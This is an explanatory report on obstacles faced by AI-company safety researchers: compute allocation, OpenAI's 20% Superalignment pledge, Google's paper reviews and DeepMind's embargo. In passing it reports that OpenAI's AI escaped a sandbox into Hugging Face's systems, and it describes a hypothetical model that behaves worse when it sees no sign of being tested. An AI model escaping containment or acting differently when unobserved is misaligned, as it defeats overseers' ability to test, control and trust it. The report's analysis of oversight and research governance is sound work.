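# Obstacles reported by safety researchers at AI companies: compute, resources and permission to publish

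## How AI companies allot compute and approve papers

OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Google's laboratory Google DeepMind makes Gemini, and Anthropic makes Claude. The three companies build some of the most capable artificial intelligence systems and employ researchers to study the harm those systems might do. Since 2020, some of these researchers have said that their employer refused them computing power, left their team short of staff or kept them from publishing their findings.

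Safety research aims to find, understand or reduce harm from AI systems. It includes alignment (getting a model to do what people intend), ethics work on issues such as bias, and studies of how AI affects society and the economy. Capability research aims to improve what models can do. Both share a company's compute, the processing capacity it uses to train models, experiment on them and run them for customers. Most of this capacity comes from specialised chips such as graphics processing units (GPUs).

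### Why safety research needs compute and inside access

Some safety research, such as interviewing users or writing policy analysis, needs little compute. Experiments on models need more, mainly because researchers have to repeat them. For example, to find out whether a model behaves worse when nothing in its input suggests a test, a team has to run it through thousands of tasks, with and without signs of a test. Because a model's answers vary from one run to the next, the team has to repeat each task enough times to distinguish a real difference from chance. To find out which stage of training produced the behaviour, it must also train several versions of the model that differ only in that stage, and test them all.

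Experiments on larger models need more compute, and small models can't always replace them. A result from a small model may not hold for a large one, and some behaviour that worries researchers, such as breaking into other computers, takes skills that small models lack. In December 2023, OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI more intelligent than people, published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). Such experiments need at least two models and a new round of training for the stronger one. Researchers also need to repeat them with models of several sizes to learn what happens as the gap between the supervisor and the supervised model grows.

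Outsiders can do much of this work too. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numerical parameters that training produces, and anyone with enough chips can then retrain those models or examine their inner workings. With the leading closed models, a customer can send text and read the reply, but the company keeps the weights, the training data and the intermediate versions saved during training private. It may also keep the design secret. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, for example, Brockman declined to describe the architecture of Astra, which OpenAI launched in September 2026.

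A researcher whose employer refuses an experiment cannot simply run it at a university if it requires the company's unreleased models, records or systems. Brockman told the same interviewer that GPT-4 finished training in about August 2022, and OpenAI released it the following March. Until then, nobody could study GPT-4 without OpenAI's permission. Research on how people come to depend on a chatbot also needs the company's permission if it uses the company's records of their conversations, as does research on containment. Brockman acknowledged that OpenAI's AI had got out of a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Both the sandbox and the records of what happened inside it belonged to OpenAI.

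### The path of a compute request

In a hypothetical example, the team that studies behaviour under testing might ask for 200 GPUs for ten days, or 48,000 GPU-hours. Brockman said OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs, and a cluster of that size provides 48,000 GPU-hours in about half an hour. Retraining several versions of a large model would take more compute. If it took 5,000 GPUs for thirty days, it would use 3.6 million GPU-hours, or a day and a half of the whole cluster.

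The team's leader includes the request in a budget for the coming period. Executives compare it with every other team's request and with what the company needs for its customers and its next large training run. Kahn's sources say OpenAI's executives reassess these budgets quarterly. Researchers there apply to top executives for computing "credits", according to *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026), a Financial Times report carried by The Irish Times. Google also has a formal allocation process, though co-founder Sergey Brin sometimes overrides it in favour of projects he thinks important, people familiar with the matter said in *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times.

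Research rarely follows a budget schedule. If a team gets a surprising result mid-quarter and needs more chips to check it, its leader has to request extra compute, which OpenAI calls "flex" compute. A senior research executive then approves the request, approves a smaller amount or turns it down.

Getting less compute than requested can be no more useful than getting none. With half the GPU-hours, a team can run only half the repetitions, and it may no longer be able to distinguish the difference it was looking for from chance. Several people close to OpenAI told the Financial Times, in the report that The Irish Times carried, that researchers outside the company's main work on language models got too little compute to validate their research, or none. Companies can also cut an allocation after approving it. Google paid $2.7 billion in 2024 to bring back Noam Shazeer, a prominent AI researcher,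 and less than two years later he told one of his teams that the company had cut the team's compute in favour of another project.

Executives may have good reasons to say no, the most obvious being that compute is scarce. In *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman told taekim that compute had been scarce inside OpenAI for years and that allocating it caused the company's most intense internal conversations. Buying more is slow and expensive. The Hindustan Times article cites an estimate by the consulting firm SemiAnalysis that the hourly price of a widely used Nvidia chip, on a one-year contract, rose 60% in a year. It also describes suppliers who insist on contracts of several years with large down payments. OpenAI dropped its video generator, Sora, during this shortage, and Brockman said the company was so short of compute that it had to cut back.

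An executive may also think the experiment is a poor one. Jerry Tworek, who led OpenAI's work on reasoning models, wanted chips and staff to study how a model could keep learning after training. People familiar with the dispute told the Financial Times that the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, disagreed with his approach and thought the existing design was more promising. That dispute was about capability research, but a safety proposal can fail for the same reason. It can also fail because it duplicates another team's work or needs access to a model that the company has locked down for security.

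### The path of a paper

Suppose the team got its chips and found that the model does behave worse when it detects no sign of a test. The team drafts a paper and submits it to pre-publication review, the company's internal check before anyone may send a paper to a conference or post it online. Companies differ in who reads what and in which order, but the reviewers' questions fall into a few kinds.

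Lawyers check for users' personal data, information the company has promised a partner to keep confidential, and inventions it may want to patent. Security staff ask whether a reader could use the paper to trigger the bad behaviour it describes in a product already on sale, or to evade the software that monitors for it. Someone on the business side asks what competitors could learn from the draft and how customers would react. Other scientists check whether the result is right, for example whether the tasks without signs of a test were simply harder.

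The approval process may leave a draft unchanged or delay its publication. An embargo is a fixed delay before researchers may release an approved paper. By April 2025, Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo for "strategic" papers on generative AI, according to the Financial Times report quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). DeepMind's researchers also often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. After six months, the model in the paper may no longer be on the market, and a rival laboratory may have published first.

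Reviewers can also ask for a clearer account of the method, or for the product's name to be removed and the conclusion softened. Such rewriting leaves the least trace of any outcome, because readers have no draft to compare with the published paper. The company can also refuse permission to publish, as DeepMind did with some papers, according to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, another account of the Financial Times report.

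A company can reasonably withhold some research. When a paper describes a flaw that attackers could exploit, the usual practice in computer security is to fix the flaw before publishing. Companies may have to withhold details permanently if they would help someone make a weapon. A paper can also do harm by violating users' privacy or by being wrong. Companies may also keep trade secrets they have paid for, although that is a better reason to withhold a training method than evidence that a product is dangerous.

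According to a blog post by Berkowitz on the same report, DeepMind has defended its tighter rules by saying that they tell researchers early what they will be able to publish, which saves wasted effort. This helps researchers choose projects, but it also means that some refusals come before the work begins, when there is no draft or result for anyone to ask about later.

### Three complaints and their proof

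Researchers who say a company obstructed them may mean that it gave them too little compute or other resources, gave them less than it had promised, or withheld a result from publication. Each claim requires different evidence.

Establishing that a safety team got too little compute would require the team's original request, an estimate of what the experiment needed, the amount the company granted and a list of what the team then could not run. Showing that the company treated safety worse than other work would take those records plus the requests and refusals of other teams. OpenAI's Sora and image-generation teams also felt short of resources, people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times. At Google, Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind and ran it until August 2026, has expressed frustration at how little compute went to long-term research, according to the Hindustan Times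 article.

Complaints about staffing are also hard to assess, because even an exact count of safety staff would not show how many people the work needs. The Mint opinion column *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* reports an estimate by Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm that searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles for people doing safety work. It found 373 at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees, or about 3%. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic said the numbers were too low but gave none of their own. Anthropic added that all its key teams did safety work.

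A broken promise is easier to prove in principle, because the promise sets the standard. To do that, the promise has to define what counts as safety work, what total the share is measured against, and over what period. The total matters a great deal if the company keeps buying chips, since 20 units are a fifth of 100 but a twentieth of 400. The promise also has to cover work that advances both safety and capability, such as training a model to follow instructions more faithfully, which a company could count under either heading.

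With the terms fixed, usage logs would show whether the company kept its word. General statements are too vague for this, such as Brockman's that much of the compute behind Astra went into safety and alignment. Even a specific figure may measure something other than what was promised. *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's own figure for the extra compute used by new monitoring. That figure is unrelated to OpenAI's 2023 promise of 20% of its compute for research on controlling superhuman AI, since a research team can't use monitoring compute for its experiments.

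Proving that a company held back a result requires a dated draft, the reviewers' comments, a record of the decision and who made it, and any published version. Comparing the draft with the published version shows what changed, and the comments may show why. If the company says the science was weak, independent experts would need to read the draft to assess that claim. The absence of a paper proves little, because researchers drop projects for many reasons of their own.

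### How much weight each kind of evidence bears

Outsiders seldom see such records, so most cases rest on weaker evidence. The order below runs from the strongest kind of evidence to the weakest. It is only a starting point, because a detailed account from several people who were present can outweigh a vague company document.

1. Company documents and logs. A chip-usage log or a reviewer's comment dates from the time of the events and does not depend on anyone's memory. The company usually chooses what to release, though, and a total published without its method is closer to a press statement than to a log.

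2. Sworn testimony. A witness who lies under oath risks prosecution, and opposing lawyers can press for detail. Testimony covers only what the lawyers asked and what the witness knew, and people on either side of a lawsuit have a stake in it.

3. Named first-hand accounts. Jan Leike, who co-led the Superalignment team, wrote after resigning in May 2024 that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Readers could see what position he had held, and OpenAI could answer him. Replies from executives rank here too. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told the Financial Times that long-term, foundational research took up most of the company's compute. He was placed to know and had an interest in saying so, and his category is far wider than safety research.

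4. Several anonymous sources. Kahn spoke to about six people familiar with the Superalignment team, who feared for their jobs or their shares in the company. Such accounts are worth most when each person saw the events separately. A large number of articles is no substitute. Slashdot, ITdaily and Berkowitz all repeat one Financial Times report on DeepMind, and so does The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), which notes that the newspaper relied on seven current and former DeepMind scientists.

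5. One anonymous source. A lone source may be right when the others are wrong, but readers have little to go on. Five of Kahn's sources said that the team's trouble getting compute grew worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and the company then rehired him; one said that the trouble had been there from the start.

6. Inference from a resignation. Shazeer left Google for OpenAI shortly after the cut to his team's compute. A grievance over chips would explain that, and so would a better offer. Tworek did give a reason when he left OpenAI, saying that he wanted to pursue kinds of research that were hard to do there. The report that its leaders had refused him compute and staff came from people close to him, who did not give their names.

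## OpenAI's promise of 20% of its compute

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced a research team called Superalignment and promised 20% of its compute to the problem the team would study. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the company's chief scientist at the time, led the team with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. Within eleven months, both men had resigned, OpenAI had closed the team, and people familiar with the team's work were saying that the company had never delivered the compute.

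### The wording of the pledge

OpenAI stated the promise twice in its announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). In the opening paragraph, OpenAI said it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it repeated the figure, added "over the next four years" after "to date", and gave the purpose as "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment".

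Superintelligence here means AI much smarter than people. Developers train models partly by having people rate the models' answers. OpenAI argued that this would fail once people could no longer reliably judge what a model was doing. The team planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and then run it on "vast amounts of compute".

Before anyone could rely on such a system, the team would need a way to train it on tasks that people find hard to assess, with help from other AI systems in assessing them. The team would also search automatically for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble inside the model, and would deliberately train some models to be misaligned to test whether its methods caught them. OpenAI set a goal of solving the core technical problems in four years.

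Journalists disagreed about what the 20% was a share of. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches new team to tackle superintelligence alignment* described it as 20% of "today's secured computing power", while the South China Morning Post wrote of the compute OpenAI had secured "over the next four years". OpenAI's phrase "to date" supports The Decoder's version, which fixes the total at July 2023. Leike did not mention a date when he said at the time that "20% of compute is not a small amount", quoted in AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). "Secured" could mean only the chips OpenAI was already using, or it could also include capacity under contract for later delivery, which would make the total larger.

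OpenAI also left some doubt about who would receive the compute. It called the Superalignment team its "chief basic research bet" but said it expected many teams to contribute. Those teams would be working on the same problem, though, and OpenAI wrote that the new team's work was in addition to its existing efforts to make current models such as ChatGPT safer and to address misuse, bias, disinformation and other risks.

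### Refused requests and the team's closure

Kahn reported in Fortune on 21 May 2024 that the team had never received the promised compute. His half-dozen sources said the team got far less than 20% in the company's quarterly budgets. When it asked for flex compute between budgets, executives routinely refused. The sources said Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about these refusals, and that others, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

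Part of the trouble may have been that nobody had turned the promise into a budget. One source told Kahn that the company never clearly explained how it would calculate the 20%. The team did not know whether to expect 20% a year for four years, 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% for the first three years and most of the compute in the fourth. Without a figure for the current quarter, its leaders could not show that any particular refusal broke the promise.

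The team still published some research. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, released in December 2023, a weaker model supervised a stronger one. The experiments addressed a problem OpenAI had raised in the announcement, namely how a model that people supervise on some tasks will behave on tasks they cannot supervise. According to Kahn's source, the shortage of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas. Kahn does not describe these ideas, so readers cannot tell how much compute they required or whether executives had scientific reasons to turn them down.

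Sutskever lost his influence in November 2023, when he voted as a board member to fire Altman and then left the board when OpenAI rehired Altman. He remained an employee until May 2024, but Kahn's sources said he never came back to work and denied reports that he was still leading the team remotely. They thought he had been the only person on the team with enough standing in the company to argue successfully for the team's compute.

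The sources split five to one over whether the trouble grew after November or had been there from the start, which matters for identifying the cause. If the shortage began in November, the loss of a powerful advocate could explain much of it. If it began in July, the crisis cannot be the whole explanation, because OpenAI was already refusing compute to the team when its co-leader was the company's chief scientist and a board member. The shortage may also have existed from the start and worsened later. The sources agreed that the team never got anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023.

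Sutskever's departure became public on 14 May 2024 (Metz, 2024, *Key player in on-again, off-again ouster of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*). On 17 May Leike explained his own resignation in a series of posts on X. He wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for the past few months and had sometimes been short of compute, and that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products". In other posts from the thread, quoted in The Blaze's *OpenAI created the Superalignment team to help keep superintelligent AI safe*, Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's "core priorities" for quite some time. He wanted the company to put much more of its effort into preparing for the next generations of models, and he listed security, monitoring, societal impact and alignment among the neglected subjects.

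Compute was therefore one part of a wider complaint. In the posts that Kahn and The Blaze quote, Leike gave no figures and did not mention the 20%. His "sometimes" is milder than Kahn's "routinely", but both can be true, because a team can be refused most of its requests for extra compute and still have enough chips in some months.

OpenAI then told the remaining staff, about 25 people, that it was closing the team and moving them elsewhere in the company. Altman and Brockman thanked Leike and wrote that the company had to keep "elevating our safety work to match the stakes of each new model". Kahn took their statement to mean that they wanted much more emphasis on testing models under development than on theoretical ways to make future models safe. That would be a reason to give a team like Superalignment less compute, but Altman and Brockman do not give it as one in the passages Kahn quotes.

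OpenAI also said that it had moved the researchers into its broader research arm instead of keeping a separate team. In *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes saw possible merit in this but granted that critics had good reason to doubt whether the new structure would give safety enough priority. Researchers who work beside the people building new models may learn about those models sooner. But ending the team also ended its budget, which was the simplest figure to compare with the promised 20%.

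### How far Fortune's evidence goes

OpenAI's exit agreements put at risk the shares of anyone who criticised the company, which helps explain why Kahn's sources stayed anonymous. Six people agreed that the team did not have 20% of the compute. They could say this without knowing the exact share, because a team with 5% or less would know that it did not have 20%.

The size of the shortfall is much less certain. Kahn published no budget, refused request or count of GPUs. He describes his sources as familiar with the team's work but doesn't say how many had belonged to it or had seen figures for OpenAI's total compute. A researcher might know how many chips the team could use but have only a rough idea of how many OpenAI had secured. The claims about McGrew and Murati would be easier to check, because any written refusals would show the date, the amount requested and perhaps the reason.

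The phrase "never delivered" in Kahn's headline is also open to question, because the evidence that OpenAI gave the team far less than 20% is stronger than the evidence that it broke its promise. The sources compared the team's allocation with 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. But one of them said the company had never explained how it would measure the 20%, and under some of the schedules this source listed, the team would have been due much less than that share in its first year.

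### The New Yorker's figure and the Musk trial

In April 2026 the New Yorker published an investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) describes it as an account of people close to Altman who doubted that he could be trusted, based partly on memos that Sutskever and others had compiled. According to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, a short summary, the investigation found that the Superalignment team had received only 1–2% of compute. This number is more precise than earlier ones, but the summary does not give its source or the total it is a share of.

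The total could be research compute alone, the compute secured by July 2023, or all of OpenAI's compute, including the chips that ran ChatGPT. If half of all compute went to research, 2% of research compute would be 1% of the whole. Any of these totals would put the team far below 20%, in line with what Kahn's sources said. But the same people may have spoken to both publications, in which case the second report would add detail but little confirmation. One of Kahn's sources also used the words "1% or 2%", but as an example of how OpenAI might spread the compute over four years, not as the team's actual share.

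Sworn evidence could have settled the number. Elon Musk, another co-founder, sued OpenAI, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft in 2024, accusing them of betraying OpenAI's nonprofit mission. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reported that the case reached a jury in Oakland in spring 2026, with Brockman and Sutskever among the witnesses. No testimony or exhibit on the 20% pledge has appeared in coverage of the trial, but the full court record may still contain some, since reporters describe only a fraction of what a jury hears.

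The testimony that surfaced was about the team's importance and its end. Sutskever told the court that the team had been doing OpenAI's most important work "for the long term", according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster*. Rosie Campbell had worked on OpenAI's readiness team, which studied the risks of artificial general intelligence. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that she testified the company had become less focused on research and more on commercial products. Under cross-examination, she accepted that those products needed computing power but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission".

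The Mendocino Voice also reports that Campbell learned at the end of 2024 that OpenAI was going to disband Superalignment, seven months after Kahn reported that it had already done so. Kahn's date is more reliable because he was writing within days of the event. The Mendocino Voice may have confused the end of Superalignment with the end of Campbell's own team.

In an October 2025 deposition for the same case, a lawyer had already asked Sutskever why he left OpenAI. In the excerpts published as *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he replied that he had "a big new vision" that felt more suitable for a new company. He did not mention compute in that answer, so his resignation is poor evidence of a shortage, even though it came in the same week as Leike's posts.

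Other witnesses disputed Musk's claim that OpenAI had abandoned its safety commitments for profit, according to Miller's *OpenAI trial concludes with testimony about Musk's outburst during company-wide meeting* (2026). The jury sided with Altman, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026). The verdict did not establish the team's share of compute.

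### OpenAI's reply to the senators

OpenAI had given its own account of the pledge two years before the trial, in answer to Congress. On 22 July 2024, Brian Schatz and four other senators wrote to Altman, citing the original announcement and Kahn's report. They asked whether OpenAI planned to honour its commitment of "20 percent of its computing resources to research on AI safety" and, if so, what steps it was taking, or if not, what the actual percentage was (U.S. Senate, 2024).

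The senators' question left out the words "to date" from OpenAI's promise and replaced "superintelligence alignment" with "AI safety". The broader term made it easier to answer yes, because far more of a company's work counts as AI safety.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied on 31 July that the company would continue to uphold the promise over multiple years, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). He described the promise as at least 20% of "the computing resources we had secured" and said OpenAI had always intended it for safety efforts across the company, not just for a specific team. Altman wrote on X on 1 August that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources "to safety efforts across the entire company", according to NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers*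 (2024).

The original announcement partly supports this. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it expected many teams to contribute, so it had not reserved all of the compute for the Superalignment team. In the fuller version of the pledge, further down, it committed the compute to a problem and did not name a team as the recipient. But readers could naturally take the pledge as a budget for one team, because the opening paragraph introduced the team and the 20% in a single sentence and dedicated the compute to "this effort".

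The announcement does not support extending the pledge to all safety work. OpenAI promised the compute for aligning superintelligence, and described the safety of current models as existing work that the new effort would add to. If the pledge covered all safety work, the company could count training ChatGPT to refuse dangerous requests or testing a product before launch, much of which it would need to do anyway to sell the product.

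Other details changed between 2023 and 2024. Kwon kept the words "had secured", which fixed the total, but Altman's post dropped them, so someone who read only the post could think that the promise covered a fifth of all the compute OpenAI would ever have. "Four years" became "multi-year", which sets no deadline, and "at least" was added. In the passage on the pledge, Kwon did not say how much compute OpenAI had used for it so far, although more than a year had passed and the senators had asked what steps the company was taking.

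### The 20% in numbers

The amount of compute OpenAI pledged depends on how the pledge is read, as a hypothetical example shows. Let C be the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, measured as the work those chips can do in a year. Suppose that the company's total is C in the first year and then triples annually, to 3C, 9C and 27C. If OpenAI devotes 20% of C to the pledge every year, the share of its total compute falls from 20% in the first year to 6.7% in the second (0.2C divided by 3C).

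| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Four-year amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of each year's total | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 8C |
| 20% of C each year | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% | 0.8C |
| 5% of C each year | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.2C |
| 1% of C for three years, then 17% | 1% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.2C |

The largest amount in the table is forty times the smallest. A reader might take Altman's post to mean the 8C version, but the words "to date" in the 2023 announcement rule it out. The differences would be smaller if the company's total compute grew more slowly. If it only doubled each year, 20% of C would still be 2.5% of the total in the fourth year.

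The experiments a team of 25 people could run would depend on how the promise was read. Suppose, again only as an illustration, that C came from 10,000 GPUs. A 20% share would be 2,000 GPUs, 5% would be 500, and 1–2% would be 100 to 200. Retraining several versions of a large model might take 3.6 million GPU-hours, as in the earlier example of a compute request. The team could finish in 75 days with 2,000 GPUs or 300 days with 500. With 100 to 200, it would need about two to four years and could run nothing else in the meantime.

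If OpenAI promised the team itself 20% of C every year, Kahn's report contradicts the claim that OpenAI kept the promise. The team existed for about ten months, all within the first year, so it should have had 20% of C during that time. The second-hand figure of 1–2% also contradicts the claim, whichever total it was measured against. Even if OpenAI's compute had tripled by the time the team closed, 20% of C would have been 6.7% of the new total.

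If OpenAI promised the team 5% of C each year, it is harder to tell whether it kept the promise. An allocation of 5% is nowhere near 20%, so Kahn's sources could be right about the amount even if OpenAI was on schedule. The New Yorker's 1–2% figure is missing the total it was measured against. It would show a shortfall if that total was C, but if the total had already tripled, the figure would equal 3–6% of C, and the team might have received its full 5%.

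If OpenAI made the promise to the team, it broke that promise by closing the team, unless it had already handed over all the compute, which none of Kahn's sources suggested. This is true under both schedules, and under one that left most of the compute to the fourth year. For example, a team receiving 5% of C a year could have received only about 4% of C by May 2024, out of the 20% due over four years, and once the team was closed it could not receive the rest.

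The fuller wording supports reading the promise as a commitment to the problem of superintelligence alignment, whoever worked on it. OpenAI has a better case on that reading, because other teams' work on the problem would count, as would work by former members of the team in their new posts. Kahn's figures cover only one team, so they cannot show that the company as a whole fell short. They do make it less likely that OpenAI was devoting 20% of C to the problem in the first year, since the team it had called its chief research bet was getting so little.

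On this reading the four years also run until July 2027. OpenAI's research plan gives some support to late spending, because the team meant to build an automated researcher first and then use vast amounts of compute. In the hypothetical, OpenAI could provide the entire 0.2C in the fourth year by devoting all its chips to the problem for less than three days. Any compute it moved to superintelligence alignment in 2026 would count. But late spending would not explain the refusals. If OpenAI had planned to spend most of the compute at the end, it could have told the team, but Kahn's source said the team never learned the schedule.

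Kwon's reading is the hardest for outsiders to contradict because it includes any safety work at the company. If one team got 1% of C, OpenAI could still spend 20% of C on safety if other teams used the remaining 19%. OpenAI has the records to show whether they did, but in his answer to the senators, Kwon did not say which projects he counted or how much compute they had used.

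## Google's review of research papers, 2020 to 2026

The best-documented complaints at Google are about permission to publish. They begin in 2020 with *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper on language models by University of Washington linguist Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru of Google and several colleagues. Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led a 12-person AI ethics team at Google.

### The Stochastic Parrots dispute

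Bender, Gebru and their colleagues argued that companies were building larger and larger language models without first considering the resources they use and the people they might harm. Training uses a great deal of energy, and the communities that suffer most from climate change are among the least likely to benefit from the models. The training text comes largely from the internet, where some groups write far more than others, so a model learns the prejudices of those who write most. The training text is also too large to document properly.

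The "parrots" are the models, which in the researchers' view put words together by probability, without understanding what they mean. People still read meaning into fluent text and may trust it when they shouldn't. The researchers wanted developers to weigh these costs before starting a project and to choose and document their data more carefully.

Google told Gebru to withdraw the paper or take its employees' names off it. According to Reuters reporters Dave and Dastin, Gebru says the company fired her after she questioned the order. Google said it had accepted her resignation and set an earlier departure date than the one she had chosen.

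Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, wrote to staff that the team had submitted the paper for review a day before an outside deadline, although reviewers needed two weeks. Members of Gebru's team replied that Google often approved papers at much shorter notice. Dean also wrote that Gebru had set conditions for staying, including that Google name everyone it had consulted about the paper. In a statement reported by Dave and Dastin, he said the paper dwelled on possible harms and left out the efforts under way to address them.

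An omission like that is normally a reason to revise a paper, for example by adding a page and a dozen references. Google's order would have ended the company's association with the argument without correcting it. The late submission may partly explain this, since a day is too short for a careful revision, but conferences usually allow changes between acceptance and the final version.

The paper came out in March 2021 with Gebru as a named author, despite Google's refusal to approve it. This was possible largely because Bender had never worked for Google and Gebru no longer did. If all the authors had been employees who wanted to keep their jobs, the paper might never have appeared.

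### The "sensitive topics" review

In December 2020, Dave and Dastin reported that Google had introduced an extra review for research on sensitive topics. They could not determine whether Gebru's paper had gone through it. Their article, which Insurance Journal also published as *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020), draws on internal webpages, correspondence and interviews with researchers. Google declined to comment.

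In 2020 Google began reviewing its scientists' papers for "sensitive topics", in addition to its existing review for problems such as the disclosure of trade secrets. On internal webpages, it asked researchers to consult the legal, policy and public relations teams before pursuing subjects such as face analysis, sentiment analysis (working out people's feelings or opinions) or sorting people by race, gender or political affiliation. Three employees said the policy began in June.

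The list covered dozens of topics, including China, Iran, Israel, religion, Covid-19, the oil industry, insurance, telecoms and home security. It also included location data, self-driving vehicles, systems that recommend or personalise web content, and research into bias in Google's own services. According to one of the webpages, projects that seemed inoffensive were increasingly raising "ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues".

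The new review started earlier than the ordinary one, which checked drafts for trade secrets. Researchers had to consult other departments, including public relations, before starting work on a sensitive topic.

Google also intervened later in the process. Dave and Dastin found at least three papers whose authors it had asked not to cast its technology in a negative light. The best-documented one is about recommendation systems, the software that chooses what to show users on services such as YouTube. Shortly before publication, a senior manager told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that they need not hide the real challenges. An earlier draft had mentioned YouTube, but a researcher later told reviewers that the authors had removed all references to Google products.

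A draft seen by Reuters raised concerns that these systems could promote disinformation, unfair results and political polarisation. The published version, *What are you optimizing for?*, says instead that the systems can promote accurate information, fairness and diversity of content. This changed the substance of the passage, replacing a risk with a benefit. The correspondence connects the review to the missing product names. It is less clear who asked for the concerns to be removed, or why the published paper did not credit Google's researchers.

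Another paper was about AI that understands foreign languages. One source said the researchers had softened a reference to mistakes by Google Translate after company reviewers asked them to. In the published version, they say they used Google Translate and, in a separate sentence, that they reviewed and fixed inaccurate translations as part of their method. A careful reader could still infer that Google Translate had made mistakes. The evidence that reviewers requested the change is weaker here, because it rests on this one anonymous source.

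The remaining paper showed that language models can reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from their training material, including a page of a Harry Potter novel. Researchers and reviewers exchanged more than 100 emails about it. A person familiar with the matter said a draft described how such disclosures could infringe copyright or violate European privacy law. The authors removed the discussion of legal risks after the reviews, and Google published the paper.

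A company lawyer has an obvious reason to object to such a passage, since someone suing Google could quote it in court. The experiment stayed in the paper, so other scientists could build on it. But regulators and copyright holders, who had the most use for the legal point, had to work it out themselves.

Google allowed all three papers to appear after they were rewritten. The emails also suggest that reviewing the paper on training data took a lot of time, although Dave and Dastin do not say how long the review delayed publication. Gebru's paper is the only one in their article that Google told an author not to publish.

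Mitchell and three other staff researchers said they believed Google was starting to interfere with crucial studies of technology's possible harms. Mitchell said that if Google blocked papers for reasons that would not be acceptable in good peer review by independent scientists, this was becoming "a serious problem of censorship". Dean's criticism that the Stochastic Parrots paper left out research could meet that standard, because peer reviewers often make the same complaint, but a request for a positive tone could not.

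Dean pointed out that Google's researchers had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in the previous year. Three papers would be at most 1.5% of that total, but Reuters could count only the cases its sources knew about. The total also doesn't show how many of those papers reviewers had changed, since a paper that lost its criticism of a product would still be counted.

In December 2020, Dean said that Google was improving its review process because too many checks could become cumbersome. Two months later, according to Reuters, research executives promised staff new procedures before July. Google would use a questionnaire to assess a project's risks, and most papers would need no extra vetting. No public record shows whether Google followed this plan, or how many papers went through extra review before and after. A faster process would not have addressed Mitchell's complaint, which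 was about the grounds for decisions.

### DeepMind's embargo and approvals

Seven current and former DeepMind scientists described stricter publication rules to the Financial Times for its report of 1 April 2025. ITdaily attributed the rules to Google's 2023 merger of its Brain research group with DeepMind. Google's reviewers had been concerned about legal trouble and the company's image in 2020, and by 2025 DeepMind was also trying to keep useful ideas from competitors.

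One current researcher, quoted by Slashdot, could not imagine DeepMind releasing the "transformer" paper today. The paper, published by Google researchers in 2017, described the design that nearly all language models now use, including those behind ChatGPT. Publishing it gave a future rival the basis of its main product, and investors were worried that Google had lost its early lead.

The six-month embargo applies to "strategic" papers on generative AI. Slashdot's excerpt describes a fixed six-month embargo, while ITdaily writes that papers sometimes had to wait up to six months. It is unclear what makes a paper strategic. Most safety research would be exempt if the word covers only new ways of building better models, but a good deal of it could be embargoed if the word covers anything that might affect Gemini's standing with customers.

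Researchers also have to persuade several colleagues, which takes time even when everyone agrees, and any one reluctant colleague can stall the paper. Three former researchers said that DeepMind was most reluctant to share innovations that competitors could exploit and results that made Gemini look worse than other models. The three may not all have had the same outcome in mind, since reluctance can lead to a delay, a rewrite or a refusal.

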